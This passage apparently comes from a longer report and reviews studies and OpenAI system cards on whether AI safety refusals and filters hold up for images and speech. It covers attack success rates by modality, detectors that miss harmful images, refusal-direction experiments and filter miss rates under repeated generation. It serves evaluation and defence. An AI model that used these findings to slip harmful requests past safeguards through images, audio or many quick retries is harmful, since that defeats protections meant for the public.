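The framework gives each side some support. In its table of risks, the column describing possible harms includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The column of required safeguards has no such condition, which favours the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". But a separate table lists a misalignment report as the response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High or Critical in any category, so OpenAI sometimes treated the two conditions together.

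The safeguards column also specifies "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by OpenAI's own staff. A complaint based on that line would need to show how widely staff used the model, not just that customers had received it.

The Midas Project's reading of the safeguards column is more natural, and OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the framework before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, made a similar criticism and wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper notes that the law doesn't define this term either, so it is uncertain whether a developer can narrow a commitment by explaining it in a single variant's card.

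The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. At that point, no authority had ruled on the complaint.

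## Independent tests of whether safety carries over between modalities

A developer that adds a modality without a new assessment assumes that its existing safeguards still work there. OpenAI's own tests supported this assumption for screenshots in 2023 and for speech in 2024. Academic researchers have since tested it on dozens of models and found that refusals carry over fairly well to speech in the leading models but less reliably to images. They also found that models often produce harmful pictures on request.

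These results depend on how much of a system the researchers could test. They can download an open model and run it without filters. They can reach a commercial model only through its developer's service, which may block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. The consumer app may have more filters. An open model's failures are therefore evidence about its training, while a commercial model's results also reflect at least some of its filters.

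### Harmful requests in images

*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared written requests with versions of the same requests that combine text and an image. It tested two commercial models and four open ones on 972 samples from eight harmful categories of MM-SafetyBench, a public test set.

| Model | Type | Refused in text | Refused with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Commercial | 83.0% | 57.0% |
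| Gemini-3-Flash | Commercial | 69.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Open | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Open | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| LLaVA | Open | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Open | 30.4% | 4.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini failed to refuse 17% of the unsafe requests in text and 43% of those with an image. The image versions were probably not so vague that the models misunderstood them. Two AI judges found that the text and image versions had the same intent in at least 97% of the unsafe pairs, although the judges were also the two commercial models under test. When the open models didn't refuse a request with an image, about 92% of their answers at least partly addressed the harmful request.

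Some newer open models do much better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They combined 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions and three kinds of written question, for about 11,300 tests per model. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful words in the image |
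|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Adding a picture to a harmful written question made little difference to most models. Models had more trouble with a neutral question about a harmful picture, and their refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across the ten models. When the image contained harmful words instead, the range was 62% to 100%. But Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B refused harmful words in an image at least as often as harmful written questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both teams tested, dropped about 30 percentage points in each study when the harm moved from the text to the picture.

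The results for harmful pictures need some caution because a picture with a neutral question is less specific than a written request, so some of the answers may have been harmless. When the image contained harmful words, the models also refused between 11% and 60% of unrelated, harmless questions, compared with at most 6% when there was no image.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found almost no difference between two commercial models' rates of harmful answers to prompts with images and to text-only prompts. Professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, and human annotators rated the answers. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 27.4% of the prompts with images and 26.2% of the text-only ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them to 19 to 20% of both. Pixtral Large, an open model from the French company Mistral, gave harmful answers more often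 to text-only prompts (60%) than to prompts with images (50%). The paper's figures for the previous generation of models contradict its summary of them, so only these newer results are usable.

The prompts may explain why this study's results differ from Zhang and colleagues'. One of the three kinds of image prompt paired a harmless picture with harmful text, and Li and colleagues found that pictures matter little in such cases. Skilled attackers also wrote the text-only prompts, which left less room for an image to raise the failure rate. GPT-5 failed on more than a quarter of the prompts with or without an image, so equal rates do not mean its safeguards are strong.

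Written safety instructions, which developers can easily add to every request, may also work less well for images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports a test of such instructions on three open reasoning models, using 100 harmful requests. With the instructions in place, the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 2.0% in text to 21.0% in images for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 0% to 51.5% for LLaVA-CoT.

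### Spoken requests

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six speech models in English and Chinese, two of them also in a "thinking" version. They presented the same requests as text, as clear synthetic speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background sounds. Speech did not substantially weaken refusals of openly harmful requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of these requests in clear speech and 82.5% in English text. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech.

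Protection of passwords and account numbers did not carry over as well. Gemini-3-Pro complied with 23.9% of written requests to repeat, format or save such details, 77.7% of clear spoken ones and 81.2% of those in varied speech. Some of these requests could be innocent, because people do ask assistants to save their own account numbers, but the right response shouldn't depend on whether the user types or talks. The open models' rates were slightly lower in speech than in text, though still above 60%.

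The varied speech did not test severe noise. Only 30% of the recordings had background sounds, such as classical music or the noise of a public place, and these were mixed in at less than half the loudness of the voice. Wang and colleagues also discarded synthetic clips in which speech recognition software got more than 5% of the words wrong, including 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English. This kept mishearing from affecting the results, but it also removed the kind of poor audio in which OpenAI had noticed weaker refusals.

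*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used real voices in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Volunteers recorded passages that were unsafe or expressed stereotypes, each followed by a short written question. For comparison, the researchers also wrote out the harmful content and presented it either alone or with a recording of silence or noise. The public version has 3,414 prompts and 26 voices.

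| Model | Type | Unsafe answers | Harmless only because the model misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | Commercial | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Commercial | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commercial | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Open | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 | Open | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Open | 10.9% | 3.5% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Open | 16.1% | 4.8% |
| Voxtral | Open | 21.9% | 0.8% |

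Unsafe answers were about twice as common in the other four languages (10.0%) as in English (5.1%), mainly because of the open models. Voxtral's rate of unsafe answers reached 28% in Spanish and French. For most open models, adding only silence or noise to a written request increased unsafe or borderline answers, and speaking the harmful part generally increased them further. Qwen3-Omni was a partial exception.

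Accent affected safety less than language did. In five of the eight models, the difference between native and non-native English speakers was negligible or not statistically significant, although the sample was small. The largest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more answers that were harmless but irrelevant, apparently because it understood them less well. This safety could disappear as the model gets better at understanding speech.

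Developers rarely publish enough information to check such differences. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found safety tests for only 11. Three of the 38 had results in a language other than English.

### Harmful pictures and output filters

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested for harmful content in outputs, using 6,802 cases on 15 models that handle text and images. Given written requests, GPT-5 produced harmful images in 26.4% of cases and harmful text in 6.2%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 were 44.0% and 36.4%, and nearly all the open models that could produce both also did worse with images. But the researchers used separate sets of scenarios for images and text, so these rates don't compare the same requests in two formats. The two Gemini figures also come from different models, one for images and one for text.

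The study also distinguished refusals by the model from blocks by the surrounding system. When GPT-5 refused a text request, the model usually wrote the refusal itself. When GPT-5 or Gemini refused an image request, the result was always an error message or no output. The protection against harmful images therefore seems to have come from filters rather than the models' safety training.

Filters designed to spot nudity or violence often miss harmful words in images. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, had five open generators draw images containing offensive words. One visual filter caught 6–16% of the images, depending on the generator, and another caught 27–46%. A toxic-language classifier run on text extracted from the images caught 50–91%, with the highest rate for FLUX, the generator that wrote most legibly. Some of the classifier's misses for other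 generators were probably words too garbled to be offensive, but it also missed misspelled words that people could still recognize.

Diagrams and forged documents are harder to catch because they may contain no offensive words. For *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 669 requests for images with a harmful purpose, such as dangerous instructions, false records and fake app screens. Of the 11 generators they tested, GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate, at 5.38%, while Nano Banana Pro refused 2.54% and Wan 2.7 Image 0.45%. The researchers used their own categories of harm, so some requests may not have broken the developers' rules.

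Zhu and colleagues then gave several detectors 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful.

| Detector | Input | Harmful images caught |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Image | 1.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Image | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image and user's request | 43.0% |
| ImageGuard | Image | 20.4% |
| Shieldstral | Image | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | Image | 62.6% |
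| GPT-5.4 with separate questions about each kind of harm | Image | 90.8% |

Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful images when it also received the user's request, so developers can catch many more by checking the two together. In the most successful method, GPT-5.4 checked whether an image contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, whether the presentation supported it, and whether any context made the image harmless. This method flagged none of 200 harmless images. However, the researchers based its questions on the same five harmful purposes they had used to write the requests, so it would probably do worse on other kinds of harm.

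None of these detectors is a commercial product's complete filter system. OpenAI's filters for GPT-4o images, for example, included a model trained to reason about the company's content policies, which is closer to the last two rows than to the small dedicated detectors. But GPT Image 2 produced almost everything Zhu and colleagues requested, despite commercial filters.

### Why safeguards fail to carry over

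When safety fails to carry over between modalities, a likely cause is that developers do much of their safety training in text. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. The model refused 89% of requests in ordinary words, but only 24% of those containing a rare expression it had learned for feet. The training had taught the model to react to certain words, but it could still draw feet as well as before.

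Li and colleagues found a similar pattern inside their ten models. They looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, that help cause refusals. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Setting those neurons to their typical activity for safe requests cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. For harmful pictures, they found between zero and nine neurons per model, and altering them had no consistent effect. Models may still respond to harmful pictures through many neurons that each contribute a little, but most of their refusals depended on a mechanism that reacts to text. This would also explain why they refused more often when an image contained readable harmful words.

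If a lack of training is the problem, safety training in the new modality should help. In the developer's own test, reported in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a model with spoken examples in its safety training refused all 520 harmful spoken requests. The test didn't compare it with a version trained without those examples, so the result only suggests that they helped.

Another cause may be the way images enter a model. An encoder turns the image into numbers that the language model processes alongside the user's words. According to *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), adding even a blank image moves the model's internal state away from the states that text produces. Unsafe requests with images may therefore not produce the states that lead to a refusal.

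Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on their four open models:

1. They recorded a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for safe written requests and for unsafe ones that it refused.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction, *d*, that leads from answering to refusing.
3. They took safe requests with images and changed the internal state from *e* to *e* + *m*·*d*, looking for the smallest *m* that made the model refuse. The median over 20 requests was the refusal boundary for images. They found a separate boundary for text in the same way.
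4. They counted how many unsafe requests were beyond the boundary without any push.

In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the unsafe text requests were beyond the boundary, but only 43% of the unsafe requests with images were. To check that the direction mattered, the researchers pushed 50 safe image requests in each model by the same amount in different directions. Pushing towards refusal made the models refuse 68–92% of the requests, while pushing in the opposite direction or an unrelated one made them refuse at most 18%.

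This is good evidence that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works when an image is present, and that unsafe images often fail to trigger it. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models to move unsafe image requests past the boundary. Refusals of these requests rose to an average of 99%, and general performance fell by less than 2%. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also reports that directions learned from text make models refuse unsafe images, but applying them could make models refuse safe images too.

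The two explanations are compatible, since a mechanism trained on text may not react to internal states that text rarely produces. But the experiments on internal states require access to those states, so outsiders can't run them on GPT or Gemini. They also cover only images that users send, and don't explain why image generators produce harmful pictures.

Speech poses a further problem because the risk can lie in the sound rather than the words. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a child's voice made requests that would be fine from an adult, such as how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request as usual, and Gemini-3-Pro answered 59.5% that way. When the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child, the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The leading speech models could usually identify such cues when asked directly, so they often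 seem to have detected the child's voice but not taken it into account.

### Refusals and added capability

Most of these studies count refusals or harmful answers, so they don't show whether a modality makes a model more useful to someone planning serious harm. But in a model rated High, a drop in refusals like the 26-point one Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-mini could matter a great deal, unless filters caught the answers.

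Zhu and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of how useful harmful images and text are. Five people rated 100 pairs, each a harmful image and its text version, on how well each would serve the harmful purpose. The images scored higher in all five categories, including material that helps someone carry out a dangerous action. The differences were largest for fake evidence and fake app screens, which depend most on looking real. Across the 11 generators, those that followed prompts more closely tended to produce more usable harmful images (a rank correlation of 0.95).

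These ratings measure how useful the images looked. The researchers did not test whether people could carry out a procedure more successfully with a diagram than with written instructions. That would require a trial in which some participants attempted a harmless laboratory task with pictures and others with text alone.

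## Image generation tested for biological risk in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI asked its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 for dangerous biological information and had an expert check the pictures. It had last reported such a test in 2023, for DALL·E 3. OpenAI described the new model as having "significantly enhanced world knowledge" and as better at following instructions and drawing dense text. In a new thinking mode, the system could reason about a request, search the web and produce several images from one prompt. These improvements also make it easier to draw a correct diagram of something dangerous.

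### The expert's judgement

OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins. A bioweapons expert examined the results and judged that in "limited cases" the pictures were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with a harmful task. In 2023, one of OpenAI's main reasons for seeing little risk in DALL·E 3 was that its pictures were inaccurate.

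The published account is only a few sentences long. OpenAI did not give the number of prompts or of accurate pictures, so "limited cases" could mean two pictures out of 20 or two out of 1,000. The account mentions only one expert, and another might have disagreed. OpenAI also did not say whether its filters were on during the test or which mode the model was in. The mode matters because in thinking mode, a language model could have looked up the facts for the image model to draw. In that case, controls on the reasoning step might prevent the problem. If the image model supplied the facts itself, OpenAI would have to rely on checking requests and finished pictures.

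The expert judged the pictures' accuracy, which is only part of their usefulness. OpenAI did not report whether novices could follow the pictures, or whether they showed anything its chat models couldn't write. Pictures could be a problem even if they added nothing to the text, because OpenAI already treated its main chat models as High in biology and restricted their written answers. A generator that drew the same information would let users get around those restrictions.

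OpenAI responded by setting its safeguards "as if this model were high capability in biology", without concluding that the model had reached that level. OpenAI defined the level in GPT-5's card as being able to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". A few accurate pictures don't prove that the model can do this. Like GPT-5's rating, the precaution seems reasonable. Its main drawback is that some students and researchers may have lost access to legitimate diagrams.

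### A policy and a monitor for pictures

OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy and applied it to all inputs and outputs of Images 2.0. A safety model trained to reason about content policies enforces the policy. It checks uploaded images as well as generated ones, since a user could upload a dangerous diagram and ask the generator to improve it. If the model flags either, the user gets no image. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse afterwards, and OpenAI sometimes suspends the accounts involved.

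To test the monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images "that fell into this risk category". It found that recall (the share of forbidden images caught) and precision (the share of alarms that were correct) were comparable to those of its similar systems for text. It gave no figures for either, although 772 images would be enough to estimate recall to within about two percentage points if, for example, the monitor caught 90% of them.

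It is also unclear how OpenAI measured precision. A monitor can raise a false alarm only on a permitted image, so a test using only forbidden images can't show any. Some of the 772 may have been harmless pictures of biology, or OpenAI may have used a second set that it didn't describe.

False alarms matter because so many images are involved. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports more than 3 billion a week across ChatGPT and the models offered to developers. A monitor that wrongly blocked one in 100,000 harmless images would block about 30,000 a week.

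### Text tests answered inside a picture

OpenAI changed its method for ChatGPT Images 2.5, whose card OpenAI published on September 8, 2026. The card covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI adapted tests that it already used for language models:

1. It took a task from an existing biology or cybersecurity test.
2. It told the image model to generate a picture containing a visible "reasoning scratchpad" and a final answer.
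3. It graded only the final answer, using the original test's criteria.

This is a converted test, like the spoken questions OpenAI had put to GPT-4o, but here the output is converted instead of the questions. Neither model crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI still kept the biological safeguards it had introduced for Images 2.0. It didn't name the tests or publish any scores, so outsiders can't tell how far below the thresholds the models were.

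A converted test has clear advantages over one expert's opinion because OpenAI can repeat it for each new version, score it by fixed criteria and compare the results with those of its language models. But it measures how well the model answers questions, whereas the expert judged whether the pictures could help someone. The grader ignored everything in the picture except the final answer, so a model could fail a written question about a piece of equipment but still draw the equipment well enough to be useful.

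The model may not need to know the answer, because someone who already has difficult written instructions could paste them in and ask for a clear illustrated version. The danger then depends on how well the model turns text into pictures, which a quiz doesn't measure.

The result for Images 2.5 is compatible with the expert's finding about Images 2.0, because the accurate pictures from April may not have amounted to High capability, or the converted test may have missed what the expert saw. OpenAI did not report giving the converted test to Images 2.0 or showing pictures from Images 2.5 to an expert.

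### Reasoning on a drawn page

A low score on the converted test could mean that the model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it struggles to reason inside a picture.

Language models usually do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps, because each step becomes input for the next. The scratchpad is meant to give an image model the same help. Whether it works depends on how the model draws. If the model draws from top to bottom, an answer at the bottom can use the reasoning above it. If it gradually sharpens a rough version of the whole picture, the answer and the reasoning develop at the same time, and the scratchpad may contribute very little. OpenAI did not explain which process Images 2.5 uses.

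An image model also has less room to reason, because a picture fits perhaps a page of legible text, while a language model can write many pages of reasoning on a hard test. The image model's answer must be legible too, since a grader may mark a correct answer wrong if the text is garbled.

A control test would help to separate these explanations. In an invented example, a language model answers 60% of a set of biology questions correctly in writing, and an image model answers 25% correctly in pictures. The testers then give both models easy questions from school science. If the language model scores 96% and the image model 92%, the picture format lowers scores only slightly, and the 25% probably reflects a lack of biology knowledge. If the image model instead scores 40%, the format lowers its score a lot, and the biology result is weak evidence about its knowledge. OpenAI did not report a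 control test of this kind, or a repeat of its own test without the scratchpad to see whether the scratchpad made any difference.

OpenAI could reply that users face the same handicap. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from the image generator must also get it within the limited space of an image, and knowledge that the model can't put into a picture is of little use to them. This defence is good if the test conditions match the product. It is weaker if users can split a problem across several pictures, or if a language model plans the picture first, as in the thinking mode of Images 2.0. The drawn scratchpad suggests that the image model had no such help in the test, though OpenAI did not say so. Given these doubts, OpenAI was right not to remove the safeguards because of the low scores.

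### Cyber risk: from argument to test

OpenAI also changed how it dealt with cybersecurity between the two cards.

| Risk | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Expert judged pictures; some accurate enough to potentially help a novice | Converted text tests; below High |
| Cybersecurity | No test; argument from inability | Converted text tests; below High |
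| AI self-improvement | No test; argument from inability | No test; argument from inability |
| Safeguards for High biological capability | Applied as a precaution | Kept as a precaution |

In April, OpenAI argued that image models cannot "create and execute code" in a way that would let someone scale up cyberattacks or enable AI self-improvement. It had made a similar argument for Sora. In September, it repeated the argument about self-improvement but tested for cyber capability, without explaining the change.

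The April argument is sound for executing code but less convincing for creating it. OpenAI advertised Images 2.0's ability to draw dense text, which could include code. A person could copy a program from an image or have another AI system read and run it. OpenAI's excellent coding models would be an easier source of code, unless they refused a request that the image generator accepted.

The September test probably added little to the capability assessment. Many of OpenAI's usual cyber tests require a model to try commands and react to the results. A model that returns a single picture can't do that, so OpenAI must have chosen tests that need only an answer or adapted the others heavily. The more practical risk is that pictures could contain forbidden code that filters designed for text would miss. OpenAI described an image-specific policy for biology, but neither card describes one for cybersecurity.

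### How many forbidden images got through

OpenAI published more numbers for harmful content in general. It ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images, about subjects such as sex and violence, and an automated grader judged each result ten times. OpenAI then checked whether either of two layers of the safety stack would have stopped the forbidden images. The prompt layer examines the request, and the image layer examines the picture.

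The table shows what happened in standard and thinking modes. The three rows of caught images follow from OpenAI's totals by subtraction.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
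| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of forbidden images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Forbidden images that got past the filters made up almost the same share of all images in both modes, roughly 0.86% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode. The filters missed forbidden images about three times as often in thinking mode (12.5% versus 3.9%), but that mode produced them only about a third as often (6.7% versus 22%). OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures.

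The overall share better shows how often these prompts succeed. By that measure the modes are equally safe, because a difference of 0.03 percentage points is too small to matter. Neither figure applies to ordinary use, since OpenAI wrote every prompt to elicit harmful output.

The share of forbidden images that the filters miss shows how much protection remains if the model's own safeguards fail. If someone found wording that made thinking mode produce forbidden images as readily as standard mode does, and the filters still missed 12.5% of them, about 2.8% of all images would be forbidden ones that got through, more than three times the published figure. The overall share alone would not reveal this weakness.

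The miss rate may be higher in thinking mode because the model turned the most obvious requests into harmless pictures. The remaining forbidden images would then have come from subtler requests, which are harder for any filter to spot, even if the filters work equally well on pictures from both modes. The results fit this explanation, because the prompt layer's catch rate fell from 77% to 48%, while the image layer's fell only from 87% to 77%. OpenAI used the same prompts in both modes, so it could check by taking those that produced forbidden images in both and comparing how many the filters missed in each.

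OpenAI ran those prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough forbidden images. Some of the 58 misses may therefore be repeated failures on the same prompt, so the 12.5% is less certain than it would be if each image came from a different prompt. The gap between 3.9% and 12.5% is still probably too wide to be due to chance.

For biological risk, the filters' miss rate matters more than the overall share. One accurate diagram can be copied without limit, and the people most likely to want it are also the most likely to seek ways around the model's training. OpenAI gave no miss rate for its biological monitor.

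### Images 2.5 against Images 2.0

OpenAI ran a similar test on the two Images 2.5 models, with Images 2.0 as the baseline.

| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Forbidden image shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

None of the differences in the last row is statistically significant, although the row seems to show steady progress. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits systems that receive the same prompts because it uses only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but the percentages for individual categories fit a total of about 2,600. At that total, the three systems showed roughly 28, 37 and 43 forbidden images, few enough that even the largest gap, 15, could be due to chance.

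Of OpenAI's 60 comparisons with Images 2.0, 12 were significant at the 5% level. OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so about three would be expected by chance. All 12 concern how often the systems produced a harmless image or blocked the request. This is decent evidence that the newer models more often answer a bad prompt with a harmless image, but not that fewer forbidden images reach users.

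Images 2.0's rate of 1.64% is also nearly twice the 0.87% that OpenAI reported for its standard mode in April. OpenAI didn't explain the difference. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards may have changed, so the 1.09% in one card and the 0.87% in the other don't show that the newer generator is less safe.

Results differed widely between categories, which the overall figures don't show. Sunburst drew harmless pictures for 10.4% of the sexual prompts, and the safety stack blocked almost all the rest. Sunburst drew harmless pictures for 86.9% of the prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, but the stack missed a much larger share of the rest. The table below assumes that every blocked request would have produced a forbidden image. If some would have been harmless, the true miss rates are higher than those shown.

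| System | Sexual content: share missed | Wrongdoing: share missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | 0.6% | 22% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 1.2% | 26% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 2.3% | 20% |

The wrongdoing figures probably depend on only about 30 images per system, so the differences between systems mean little, but the difference between the two kinds of content is much too large to dismiss. Nudity is visible at a glance, while the harm in a set of instructions or a forged document lies in what it conveys. Zhu and colleagues found that most dedicated image detectors also missed the majority of pictures of this second kind. Biological diagrams are closer to these pictures than to nudity, which is a good reason for a separate policy and monitor.

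OpenAI warned that its automatic labels might contain errors and that the findings apply only to the fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. It gave no score for permitted requests in either card, although it had published one, called not_overrefuse, for GPT-4o's images, so outsiders can't tell whether the newer safeguards block more harmless images than the old ones did.

### Deepfakes and animation

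The first new danger OpenAI described in both cards was more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones. It did not assess this as a catastrophic risk because it had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. The closest measurement of this danger is the share of political prompts that produced a visible forbidden image, which was 1.06% for Images 2.0, 0.71% for Flare and 0.35% for Sunburst. These differences weren't significant either.

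OpenAI also tried to make its images easier to recognize. For Images 2.0, it added an invisible watermark that it could check with internal tools. For Images 2.5, it adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark alongside the C2PA metadata it already used.

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the next version on November 4, when people were making 4 billion images a week. OpenAI also published a system card for this version, covering its capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and provenance. The new version can make short animations (GIFs). An animation can show the steps of a procedure in order and the hand movements involved, so a test of still pictures could underestimate how much the new version would help a novice.

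Images 2.6 is also 50% faster, and its Flare model can produce a low-quality image in as little as six seconds, fast enough for 100 attempts in ten minutes. If each attempt had the 1.41% chance of producing a forbidden image that OpenAI measured for the previous Flare model, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one such image would be about 76%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI may suspend the account first, but a small failure rate is less reassuring when generation is faster.

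### What the results imply about 2025

OpenAI ran no new catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. The Images 2.0 result does not prove that this was a mistake, because Images 2.0 came more than a year later, had more knowledge, produced more legible text and could search the web. GPT-4o's images may well have been too inaccurate to help anyone.

The result weakens the more general premise that image output leaves a model's catastrophic-risk assessment unchanged. OpenAI had an expert review the images and learned enough to write a new policy and build a new test for its monitor. That work was still necessary even though OpenAI had far more text results by 2026.

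OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) announced Images 1.5, an intermediate version, on December 16, 2025. The post promises denser and smaller text and more reliable instruction following. One example prompt asks for 36 specified items in a grid, whereas OpenAI had said that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects. The post credits more than 20 people for work on safety and policy, but it contains no safety results and doesn't mention a system card. This is one reason it is hard to tell when generated images became accurate enough to matter for biological risk.

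OpenAI seems not to have published a system card for Images 1.5. The Images 2.0 card links to a system card for GPT-4o's image generation but only to the launch post for version 1.5. OpenAI described the safety stack of Images 2.0 as built on the same foundations as that of 1.5, but readers have to go back to the GPT-4o addendum, which covers a weaker generator, to see how those foundations performed.

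OpenAI could still find out whether the 2025 judgement was correct. It kept the original generator available inside ChatGPT when it released Images 1.5, so it could run the April 2026 prompts on both older models and have experts judge all the pictures without knowing which model produced them. If only the pictures from Images 2.0 were accurate enough to help a novice, the decision to launch GPT-4o's generator without such a test would look justified. If the pictures from Images 1.5 were also accurate enough, then for four months OpenAI offered a generator that would have warranted the same safeguards.

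## Live voice and model updates in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), a five-page document dated July 8, covers GPT-Live-1, the default voice model for paying ChatGPT users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users. Both are full-duplex, meaning that they keep listening while they speak, and both can delegate harder work to one of OpenAI's text models. Combining two models in this way raises the same question as ChatGPT Images 2.0. When that system drew an accurate picture of something dangerous, outsiders couldn't tell whether the facts came from the image model or a language model.

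GPT-Live-1 delegates some of the work and handles the rest itself, so it only partly brings back the chain of models that ChatGPT used for voice before GPT-4o.

### Tests on real and synthetic speech

OpenAI built two new sets of content tests for voice. The first uses recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations. For the second, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to speech. It ran both with delegation available, as in the released product, and compared the new models with those used in the older Advanced Voice Mode.

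| Content | Real prompts, older model | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
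| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

Scores for illicit behaviour improved greatly in both sets, and the mini model's score also rose, from 0.60 to 0.94 on real prompts. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did much better than the older model on synthetic prompts but somewhat worse on real ones, although OpenAI found that the drop was not statistically significant. It explained that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with users who keep pushing. Emotional reliance tends to build up over such conversations, so the real prompts are probably the better guide to this risk. OpenAI had not measured emotional reliance in GPT-4o's card.

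The scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the real-prompt set around cases that the older models had handled badly. Two equally safe models might each fail on 10% of prompts, independently. If testers keep only the prompts on which the first model failed, the second will fail on about 10% of them and look far safer. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the older model still scored 0.96 in two categories, but it favours the newer model in the same way.

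It is also unclear how much the first set tests the models' handling of audio. OpenAI wrote that it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and then graded it. If the model received the transcripts rather than the audio, the test would miss anything conveyed by the sound of a voice. For the synthetic set, OpenAI stated that the input was audio. Neither set has a score for permitted requests, so the new models may have become safer partly by refusing more. GPT-4o's card included scores for both prohibited and permitted requests.

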